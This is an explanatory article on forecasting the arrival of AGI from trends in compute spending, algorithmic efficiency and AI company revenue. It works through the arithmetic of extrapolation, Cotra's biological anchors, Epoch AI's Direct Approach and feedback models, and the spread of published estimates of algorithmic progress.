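# Which trend should drive AGI timeline forecasts: compute spending, algorithmic efficiency or revenue

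## How a trend becomes a forecast of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, in some cases by decades, but many use the same method. They take a quantity that has grown steadily for some years, extend the trend, and find the date when it reaches a level they take to mean AGI. The three candidates for this quantity are what companies spend on computing hardware, the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result, and the revenue of AI companies.

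Every forecast of AGI from a trend requires four choices: a milestone, which is what the AI must be able to do; a series to extend; a threshold, which is the value of the series assumed to correspond to the milestone; and an assumption about how growth will change before the series reaches that value. Forecasters can learn a lot from data about the series and something about its future growth, but very little about the threshold, because nobody has yet seen what value any of these series will have when AGI appears.

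### The arithmetic

If a series grows by the same factor every year, its present value multiplied by that factor once for each year of waiting must equal the threshold. Solving for the wait gives:

years = log(threshold / present value) / log(yearly growth factor)

The logarithm can use any base. If a source gives a doubling time of m months, the yearly growth factor is 2^(12/m), so a doubling time of six months means fourfold growth a year.

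Suppose a forecaster expects AGI when a hypothetical series, now at 10 and quadrupling every year, reaches 1,000. The series has to grow a hundredfold, which takes log(100)/log(4), or 3.3, years. Reaching a threshold of 10,000 would take 5.0 years, so a tenfold disagreement about the threshold moves the date by only 1.7 years. The growth rate matters more here. If the series only doubles every year, reaching 1,000 takes 6.6 years instead of 3.3.

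Setting the threshold wrong by a factor of ten changes the forecast only slightly if growth is constant, but can change it drastically if growth slows. Suppose the same series quadruples in its first year, but the logarithm of its growth factor shrinks by a fifth every year after that, so that the factors are 4, 3.0, 2.4 and so on. The series now reaches 1,000 after 4.9 years, a modest delay, and 10,000 after about 25 years. It never reaches 11,000, because its total growth converges on a factor of 1,024.

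Growth could plausibly slow. In its article *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours expects growth in computing and in the research workforce to run into limits around 2030. Growth could also speed up if AI comes to do much of AI research.

### Milestones

People use "AGI" for several milestones, some much more demanding than others. The AI Futures Project, a group that builds models of AI progress, avoids the word where it can and forecasts the first three milestones below.

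| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI can take over AI research itself |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Most remote work | AI can do most of the tasks that people do from a distance through a computer |
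| All remote work | AI can do every such task |

The Automated Coder milestone concerns one occupation at one company. It could be reached while AI remained a poor lawyer or manager, and even a poor judge of which experiments to run. Automating all remote work would require AI to do all of these well. A single text can use more than one milestone. 80,000 Hours first describes AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, and later, when it extrapolates revenue, as AI that can do most remote work tasks, which is a weaker requirement.

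Two forecasts with different dates may therefore express the same view if they refer to different milestones. According to 80,000 Hours (October 2026 version), the AI Futures Project expects an Automated Coder around 2027 to 2030, and AI better than human experts at almost all cognitive tasks one to three years after that. Forecasters can also disagree sharply while giving the same date, as when one expects the Automated Coder in 2032 and another expects all remote work to be automated that year.

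It also matters whether a milestone requires AI to be able to do the work or to actually be doing it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for research. AI may be able to match human researchers at equal cost while companies keep employing humans because of regulation or slow adoption. The same can happen in any occupation, so the two milestones can be years apart. Forecasters may also mean different things by a date. One may give the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, another the earliest year that seems plausible, and a third a year that assumes no government slows the work down.

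### What each trend measures

**Compute spending** is an input. It is what companies pay for chips, or for time on other people's chips, and what it buys is arithmetic. One arithmetic operation by a computer is a FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training one model. Spending and compute grow at different rates because chips improve:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar

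*Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Multiplying the two implies that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth Epoch AI gives for the training compute of frontier language models. This is only a rough check, since the compute series starts in 2020 and the chip series in 2023. As an example of the gain in chips, Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what its P100 cost at launch in 2016, in 2025 dollars, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

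The split matters for forecasting because spending and chip improvements have different prospects. If spending stopped growing, better chips would still multiply the compute that a fixed budget buys by 1.49 each year. A hundredfold increase would then take 11.5 years, compared with 2.9 years at the recent rate of fivefold growth a year.

A forecast based on "compute" can also extend either the total computing power of AI chips sold or the compute used in the largest training runs. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the computing power of chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, half the growth factor for frontier training runs.

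**Algorithmic efficiency** is a ratio that researchers have to infer. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so halving the compute doubles the efficiency. Their simple illustration is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By 2026, algorithmic progress had cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 times a year.

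An outsider can estimate compute by counting chips and hours. Estimating algorithmic efficiency requires comparing models from different years and working out how much of the improvement would remain if they had all used the same compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) did this with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters (its adjustable values) and the amount of text it was trained on. The paper adjusted the equation so that a parameter or a piece of text could count for more in later years, and called the adjusted quantities "effective" parameters and "effective" text. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the amount of text, so the growth rates from these two adjustments add up to the growth rate that algorithms contribute. The paper estimated that the compute needed for a given performance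 halves about every eight months, which is a little under threefold progress a year.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate from 231 language models with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months per halving of required compute, or 1.8 to 6.3 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates across the literature from 3 to 60 times a year. One reason for the uncertainty is that the measured rate depends strongly on which older algorithm serves as the reference, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows.

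Falling AI prices are easy to look up, but they reflect more than algorithmic efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. Those drops also reflect better hardware, pricing decisions and extra spending on training to make models cheaper to run.

**Effective compute** combines the first two trends in a single number:

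effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Effective compute is the amount of compute a developer would need to match today's model using the base year's algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. For recent years, 80,000 Hours multiplies fourfold annual growth in training compute by threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency to get twelvefold growth a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result from 11.25 down to ten.

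They also warn, with some reason, that errors in the factors compound. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows by between 3 and 60 times, effective compute grows by between 15 and 300 times. A millionfold increase then takes 5.1 years at the slowest rate and 2.4 at the fastest. Disagreement about the threshold adds further uncertainty.

**Revenue** is an outcome, the amount customers pay for models that already exist. Forecasters usually extend the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of frontier models, at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

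The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a less reliable figure than it looks, because when customers buy through a cloud platform, OpenAI books only its own cut while Anthropic books the full price. A more serious problem is that revenue grows both because models improve and because more people adopt existing models. You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving altogether. Revenue could therefore rise without AI coming any closer to AGI.

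Revenue at least has a threshold that non-specialists can debate. 80,000 Hours proposes $10 trillion a year as an order-of-magnitude guess, since $100 trillion would be close to world output and $1 trillion seems too little. If revenue triples every year, changing the threshold by a factor of ten moves the forecast by 2.1 years.

None of the three trends tracks data separately, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it with compute and algorithms as a driver of progress. A shortage of good data could slow AI development even if spending kept rising.

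### How the trends feed one another

Companies buy chips with revenue and with money from investors, who expect more revenue later. They use the chips to train models, serve customers and run experiments that test new ideas. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which together with more training compute produce more capable models. Those models bring in the revenue that pays for the next chips. Efficiency can also raise revenue more directly, by making AI cheaper. OpenAI argued in a 2026 post about its prices that when AI is cheaper, more work is worth giving to it.

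Cunningham and colleagues model this loop with equations. Algorithmic improvements depend on human researchers, existing AI systems and compute for experiments. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data, and economic output finances more compute and data. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by one per cent, and the strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. In a hypothetical loop of three links, each with an elasticity of 0.8, an initial increase of one per cent would lead to a further increase of about half a per cent after one pass through the loop.

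OpenAI's own figures show how closely compute and revenue can move together. Its chief financial officer reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that its compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar reads this as revenue tracking available compute, and believes that more compute would have brought in customers faster. Three yearly figures cannot show whether compute drives revenue or the reverse, and OpenAI has a motive to prefer her reading because it has to raise money for chips. For a forecaster, though, the direction matters less than the fact that the two rose together.

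If all three trends lead to the same forecast year for AGI, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated measurements, because a single event could make all three forecasts wrong. If investors lost confidence, for example, chip orders would fall, researchers would run fewer experiments, algorithms would improve more slowly, and companies would have weaker models to sell and less capacity to serve them.

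The measurements also overlap, because algorithmic efficiency is measured as the improvement in models that compute doesn't explain. A researcher who overestimates the growth of compute will therefore tend to underestimate the growth of efficiency. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, in which case part of the efficiency trend would fade if compute stopped growing.

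The two trends are still partly independent because the links in the loop take time. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and Friar says that companies must commit to compute years in advance. Spending therefore reflects what investors and managers expected some time ago, and later revenue can prove them wrong, so a gap between the two trends is more informative than agreement. The thresholds also rest on separate guesses. 80,000 Hours bases its $10 trillion threshold on wages and world output, and an error there doesn't affect how many FLOP it would take to train an AGI.

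## The case for forecasting from compute investment

Forecasters who work from compute point out that many of the methods behind today's systems are decades old and began to beat their rivals only when researchers could run them on much more hardware. In a 2022 guide to this kind of forecasting, Epoch AI also compares growth rates. Compute had grown by a factor of ten billion since 2010, and the efficiency of image-recognition algorithms by a factor of 44 since 2012. The comparison somewhat overstates compute's lead, because the factor of 44 leaves out algorithms that make a new kind of model possible instead of reducing the compute an old kind needs. The gap is still large enough to suggest that compute contributed most to the pace of progress.

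Performance also improves predictably with compute. As developers increase a language model's parameters and training text together, its prediction error falls along a smooth curve. With the constants that Epoch AI uses for this curve, ten times more training compute removes about 30 per cent of the error that training can still remove. Average scores over many benchmark tasks rise fairly smoothly with scale, though individual skills can appear abruptly. A forecaster can therefore expect more compute to produce better models, even without knowing what researchers will discover next.

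Compute also has practical advantages for forecasters. It comes in standard units, which data and ideas lack. Large data centres also take years to build, so anyone who follows construction can see a good part of the compute that companies will have in 2028, whereas researchers can't schedule discoveries in the same way. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective on the best-known compute forecast, recalls that planned data centres implied continued growth at about the established rate.

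Data matters too, but it doesn't need to grow as fast as compute. The most compute-efficient way to train a larger model is to increase its parameters and training text at about the same rate, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs only about ten times as much text.

### Biological anchors

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Her report ran to more than 200 pages. When she released it, Cotra (2020) warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many of its numbers were still changing.

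Her milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asks when a developer could afford the compute to train a single model that would have that effect when run in many copies. The question has two parts: how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, and when somebody could pay for it.

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra asked how much computation had gone into "training" the human brain, the only general intelligence known to exist. Because the question has no single answer, she developed six, called the biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

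| Anchor | What the training compute corresponds to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with the brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
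| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

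For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that an average ancestor did about as much computing as a nematode worm. She multiplied this by the roughly 10^21 ancestors alive at any time and added up the result over evolutionary history. The lifetime anchor was about 10^27 FLOP, but she raised it to 10^28 because engineers' creations are usually less efficient than nature's, and because the lower figure implied that existing systems such as AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, already had a substantial chance of being transformative.

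The three neural-network anchors carry 65 per cent of the weight. For these, Cotra assumes that the model performs as many FLOP as a brain does in the time a person takes to absorb the same data, which for language means three or four words per second. She then derives the number of parameters from the usual ratio between a network's operations and its parameters, and uses scaling laws to estimate how many training examples that many parameters need. The last input is the length of each example, which she calls the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience the model must go through before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. That is immediate for predicting the next word but might take years for running a company. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest source of uncertainty in the report. Each of her horizon ranges is a thousand times longer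 than the one before, and moving up one range raises the median requirement about 300-fold.

To find out when a developer could afford these amounts, Cotra projected three trends from 2025 to 2100:

- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the GDP of the largest economy.
- The price of computation halves about every two and a half years and levels off after falling by a factor of a million.
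- Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, with a limit that depends on the anchor.

Until the ceilings are reached, these assumptions together imply that effective compute grows about 2.5 times a year. The resulting probability of transformative AI was 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. By August 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040.

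The evolution anchor's compute threshold is 10^13 times the lifetime anchor's. How much this gap matters depends on how fast compute grows. Crossing it would take 33 years at 2.5-fold annual growth, but 11 years at fifteenfold annual growth, which is about the recent rate for effective compute.

Readers can also keep the framework while rejecting Cotra's numbers. One reviewer, commenting under *Draft report on AI timelines*, likened the framework to a climate model rather than a line drawn through past temperatures. Someone who thinks data is the real constraint can raise the compute requirement and replace the rate at which it falls with a rate for progress in gathering data. This flexibility helps readers compare opinions, but it means the framework by itself doesn't favour any date.

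### A threshold from scaling laws

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a threshold that doesn't involve the brain. They called their method the Direct Approach because it derives the threshold directly from a scaling law. It assumes that if a model's work is indistinguishable from an expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the expert, since any shortcoming would show in the work. If a model could write scientific papers that nobody could tell from real ones, it could do much of the work of science.

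Epoch AI uses a scaling law in which the prediction error L of a language model depends on its number of parameters N and the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in its training text, D:

L = E + 306 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

E is the error that remains however large the model becomes, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest, L − E, measures how far the model's writing differs from the human kind. In statistical terms it is the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge who is trying to tell the two apart. The evidence adds up from token to token, so the judge needs

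tokens = ln(odds) / (L − E)

to reach given odds of being right. A person is a much worse judge. Epoch AI multiplies the number of tokens by a "slowdown factor", with a median of 53, for how much more text a human judge needs than an ideal one.

The threshold also depends on how much text the model must produce without being detected. Epoch AI estimates this at between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, with a middle value of about 21,000; an average scientific paper has around 5,600. If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens to detect the model, an ideal judge needs about 400. If odds of ten to one count as reliable detection, L − E must equal ln(10)/400, or about 0.0058. The combination of parameters and text that achieves this with the least compute takes about 10^34 FLOP, close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

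The result is very sensitive to its inputs, even though the derivation looks more exact than the brain comparisons. Error falls so slowly with compute that a tenfold change in the slowdown factor moves the threshold by a factor of about three million. Epoch AI's 15th and 85th percentiles for that factor are 10 and 290, and this range alone spreads the threshold over more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI got these values by polling its own staff and calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective of its parameters. The scaling law also comes from models trained on ordinary internet text, which may be easier to imitate than science.

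Epoch AI regards the result as a soft upper bound, because somebody may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less compute than imitating human text. It therefore moves its estimates closer to 10^25 FLOP, the scale of the largest training run in 2023, keeping five-sevenths of each estimate's distance from that figure in orders of magnitude. This lowers the 10^34 in the example above to a little over 10^31. Epoch AI also treats the lowest thresholds as less likely, because runs of up to 10^25 FLOP hadn't produced transformative AI.

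The supply side resembles Cotra's, with more recent data. Spending starts at an estimated $61 million for the largest run of 2023, and its growth slows as it approaches a ceiling, which Epoch AI puts at between 0.014 and 1.5 per cent of world output. With its default settings, the model gives a 57 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050. The median is 2029, and the 90th percentile is 2084. Epoch AI presents these figures as the output of simple extrapolation and says they aren't its researchers' overall views.

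Although compute spending can be measured, a forecast based on it can change considerably depending on which models the forecaster selects from the same records. In October 2023 Epoch AI raised its range for yearly growth in spending from 34–91 per cent to 146–246 per cent when it switched from the trend for the very largest training runs to the trend for all significant runs in its data.

### When automation feeds back into growth

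In both Cotra's model and the Direct Approach, AI has no effect on how fast hardware, algorithms or budgets grow until compute reaches the threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, raised a version of this problem around 2004 with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer hardware to improve at its usual pace for decades after machines had matched the brain. Yudkowsky reasoned that this pace came from human researchers, so it should change once machines do the research.

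In Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, this effect begins in the years before full automation. Like Cotra, he sets a compute threshold, but his is for AI that can do every task, and he adds a lower one for AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks. Between the two thresholds, AI gradually automates research on software and hardware. Each newly automated task adds to the research effort, which improves algorithms and chips. These improvements raise effective compute, helping AI to automate the next task. Investors also spend more as AI becomes more valuable.

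With Davidson's default settings in 2023, AI could do all tasks around 2040. Without the feedback from partial automation to progress, the date was 2053, 13 years later. The strength of this feedback depends on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all tasks than to do the first fifth of them. If the gap is small, AI has little time to speed up progress before full automation, while a larger gap gives the speedup longer to accumulate but also requires more progress.

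Epoch AI's GATE, released in 2025, extends the loop to the whole economy. Automation raises output, which funds more investment in chips and research, so GATE calculates compute spending within the model, whereas Cotra used a fixed curve. With its median settings, GATE projects AGI in 2034. Epoch AI had already noted that models which only extend trends tend to overstate the chance of AGI being very far off, because they leave out how AI could speed up its own development. Feedback models require extra assumptions, above all about how much research AI can take over and how much faster research then goes, and neither assumption has a long track record.

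### Where compute stands in 2026

Epoch AI assumed that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million and got 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which implies about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in total. If cost and compute keep growing at their recent rates, 3.5-fold and fivefold a year, the largest run three years later would cost about $2.6 billion and use 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These extrapolations may be well off for any actual model. Developers of closed models seldom publish the compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it from what they can learn about chips and training times.

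OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts roughly tripled each year to 2025, and its computing power grew even faster because newer chips do more work per watt. The computing power used in the largest training run is also growing faster than that of the AI chips sold worldwide, which grows only 2.5-fold a year. The largest run's share of the world's new chips therefore doubles every year, which can't continue indefinitely.

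Cotra's thresholds assume the algorithms of 2020, so a rough comparison with the present has to adjust for progress since then. If efficiency has improved threefold a year, or about 700-fold in all, then 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to 2 × 10^30 FLOP in 2020. That is about 200 times the lifetime anchor and about a fiftieth of the short-horizon anchor. AI hasn't yet changed the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so the lifetime anchor was probably too low, as Cotra suspected when she gave it a weight of 5 per cent. Compute has not yet reached any of the anchors to which she gave most of the weight.

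### Whether the thresholds say anything about dates

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach. He presents his case as a series of invented conversations with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. The date of AGI, he argues, depends on how much compute is available, on how much people know about building minds, and on how much compute it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AGI arrives when

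H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

where H is the available compute, K is knowledge and R is the compute required given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph H. They have only poor measures of K, and they know almost nothing about R.

His main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations a second. He projected that supercomputers would match this by about 2010 and expected strong AI around then. He reasoned that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. Supercomputers reached his figure in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. His hardware forecast was close, but he underestimated the computation required because he counted only what it takes to run a brain and left out what it takes to train one. Nobody in 1988 had much reason to consider training,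 since most AI programs of that time didn't need much of it.

Cotra does count training, but Yudkowsky thinks she makes the same kind of mistake. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy so differently that the comparison is worthless, and he expects they use computation just as differently. The analogy is persuasive against a threshold based only on the brain, but less so against the Direct Approach, because experiments show that language models improve predictably with more compute, whereas nobody has found that they improve with more watts as such. Those experiments still don't establish how small the error has to be for AGI, so R remains uncertain under the Direct Approach too.

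Yudkowsky also argues that a threshold based on the methods of 2020 is more likely to be too high than too low, which makes it a poor median. Developers look for methods that need less compute, and in three decades they will probably find one that a forecaster in 2020 couldn't have described. Cotra does allow for better algorithms, but as a steady reduction in the compute that a fixed method needs. If that were accurate, Yudkowsky says, researchers could have matched the language model GPT-2 with techniques from before 2017 and only about twice the compute. He finds this implausible. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives him some support, because it reports that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale.

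Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the anchors. Karnofsky treats them as a way to bound the date of AGI. If training a giant model by known methods would work, then once somebody can afford to do it, AGI will come by that route or by a cheaper one, so new methods can only bring the date forward. He quotes Cotra's report to show that she too had said her probabilities, taken alone, should be underestimates. She still read them as a rough central estimate, because other considerations suggested lower probabilities. In the near term, regulation, testing or missing datasets could hold AI back even when the compute was affordable.

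This addresses the criticism that Cotra ignored better methods, but it also considerably limits what the anchors can show. An upper bound can persuade somebody who expects AGI in 2150 to expect it sooner, and Karnofsky says the main use of the anchors is to move people away from the intuition that AGI is nowhere close. He accepts that they give people who expect AGI soon on other grounds no reason to change their minds. On his blog, Cold Takes, he picks out two conclusions that depend on fewer estimates, though neither gives a year for AGI: AI models will probably match the brain in size within a decade or so, and even the long-horizon and evolution thresholds will probably become affordable this century.

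Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also disagreed about the track record of such forecasts. Yudkowsky cited Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050, published in 2020, fits it exactly. Karnofsky replied that a line through past forecasts doesn't match the rule closely, and that people who used Cotra's report had reached medians ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40. He also thought Moravec had done well, because if transformative AI arrives by the middle of this century, Moravec's 1988 forecast of about 2010 to 2020 was far better than the common assumption that it would never happen. That is a fair defence of Moravec's optimism, but it doesn't show that he was right because he counted the brain's operations.

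The remaining disagreement is over whether the expensive route would work at all. If it wouldn't, the bound based on it doesn't hold. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought it would probably fail. He expected the design behind the GPT models to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, however much compute developers gave it. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design was a strong contender, given decades of further work on methods and training environments. Companies have since built models far more capable than GPT-4, but they changed their training methods as well as adding compute, so we can't tell from their success how far compute alone would have gone.

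## The case for forecasting from algorithmic efficiency

Adding compute requires more chips, buildings and power, but a company can use a better training method on the chips it already has. If researchers learn to train the same model with a third of the compute, each chip can do the training work that used to take three, and so can any chip the company buys later. Anyone who forecasts from compute has to assume some value for this multiplier.

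A forecast can be far off if it assumes the wrong rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's assumption amounts to efficiency growing by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4 a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a personal-opinion article, puts the rate at about tenfold a year, twice the growth factor of frontier training compute. The article suggests that Cotra's low figure may have made her median more than a decade too late. It also points to a recent year in which models improved although training compute had grown little, an improvement that a forecast from compute alone would not have predicted.

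AI can also speed up algorithmic research before other parts of AI development, because so much of that research is writing code and running experiments. OpenAI sees evidence that both are getting faster. It warns that the work AI can't yet do will take up more of its researchers' time, and that compute may hold progress back more as other obstacles shrink. Even so, a company can use a new method in its next training run without waiting for a new data centre.

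### How researchers measure the rate

The basic method is to fix a level of performance, find the least training compute that reached it in successive years, and take the ratio. Suppose a hypothetical model scores 60 on some test in January 2024 after 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and another scores 60 in July 2025 after 10^24 FLOP. The compute has fallen eightfold in a year and a half, so

yearly gain = 8^(1/1.5) = 4

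Researchers can also hold compute constant and compare performance. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Epoch AI infers from how MMLU scores rise with compute that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 2 to 5 per year.

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains can be very wrong when they compare models released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Comparisons over longer periods would average out such anomalies, but tests seldom stay useful for long, because one that separates good models from bad this year may be too easy for all of them in two years.

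The result also depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. The 44-fold gain in image recognition comes from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who used the performance of AlexNet, a network from 2012, as their target. That gain means efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easier target would have made algorithms look less important, because early models could have reached it with a little more compute. With a very hard target, an early model might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so nearly all the improvement would look algorithmic.

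Fitting one equation to many models reduces dependence on a single target. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used more than 200 results from two standard collections of text, covering 2012 to 2023. It estimated that efficiency grew about threefold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.8 to 5.3. The equation makes efficiency depend only on the date, as if all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI says this is clearly false and could bias the result substantially in either direction.

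### Putting many tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round the short life of tests by combining 38 of them. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, and α sets how steeply the score on that test rises. Many models have scores on several of the tests, so the equation can place all 179 on one scale, even those with no test in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach.

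They then relate capability to training compute F:

C = k ln(F) + b

The slope k is the capability that extra compute adds when the training method stays the same, and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average slope across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models of different sizes that share a training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

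This estimate is some of the best numerical evidence for forecasting from algorithmic efficiency. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. If better methods supplied 0.30 of that, the other 0.25 corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, close to the growth Epoch AI reports. Algorithms and compute would then have contributed about equally. The split is rough because the two rates come from slightly different sets of models.

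The estimate is also fragile, because k is based on only twelve models. LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and 20 times a year. A lower k means that extra compute explains less of the improvement and methods explain more. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Their range across the three families runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50 times a year. When they follow the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rises to 9 times a year.

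The highest estimates come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses an index that averages ten tests. For each of a series of scores on the index, Scher fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model. The median efficiency gain across these lines is 16-fold a year. Weighting the score levels by his own judgement, he gets an average of 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

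The median is more reliable than the weighted average. In Scher's results, the rates for individual levels range from 2 times a year to about 30,000 times. Removing the level with the highest rate lowers the weighted average from 57 to 25 but leaves the median at about 16. Scher treats neither figure as final and expects about a 20-fold improvement the following year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
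|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition from 2012 | 1.7 | Depends on the target |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8–5.3 (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier language models on 38 tests | 6 | 1–50 (across families) |
| Epoch AI | All training, author's best guess | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| MIRI | Reaching levels that others had already reached, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2–200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |

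A rate between 2 and 5 times a year falls inside every range given for language models, which makes it a cautious choice. But the rows measure different things, so their overlap doesn't prove that they share one true value.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Forecasting the first AGI requires knowing how much improved methods help a leading developer reach a new level. This is harder to measure because nobody has trained a model using 2023 methods and 2026 compute. Researchers instead train small models with the old methods and extrapolate.

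A follower usually reaches a capability faster than the leader did, because it knows that the goal is possible and may know how the leader got there. It can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute used to train that model.

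Distillation can look like a large gain in efficiency because the usual measure leaves out the compute used to train the teacher model. Suppose the first model at some level of capability takes 10^26 FLOP and a distilled copy takes 3 × 10^24. The measured gain is 33-fold, but the copy required the original, and the two together took 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce known capabilities, but does little to help a developer go beyond the best existing model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their calculation for a related reason, which is that the compute of the final training run does not account for what these models can do.

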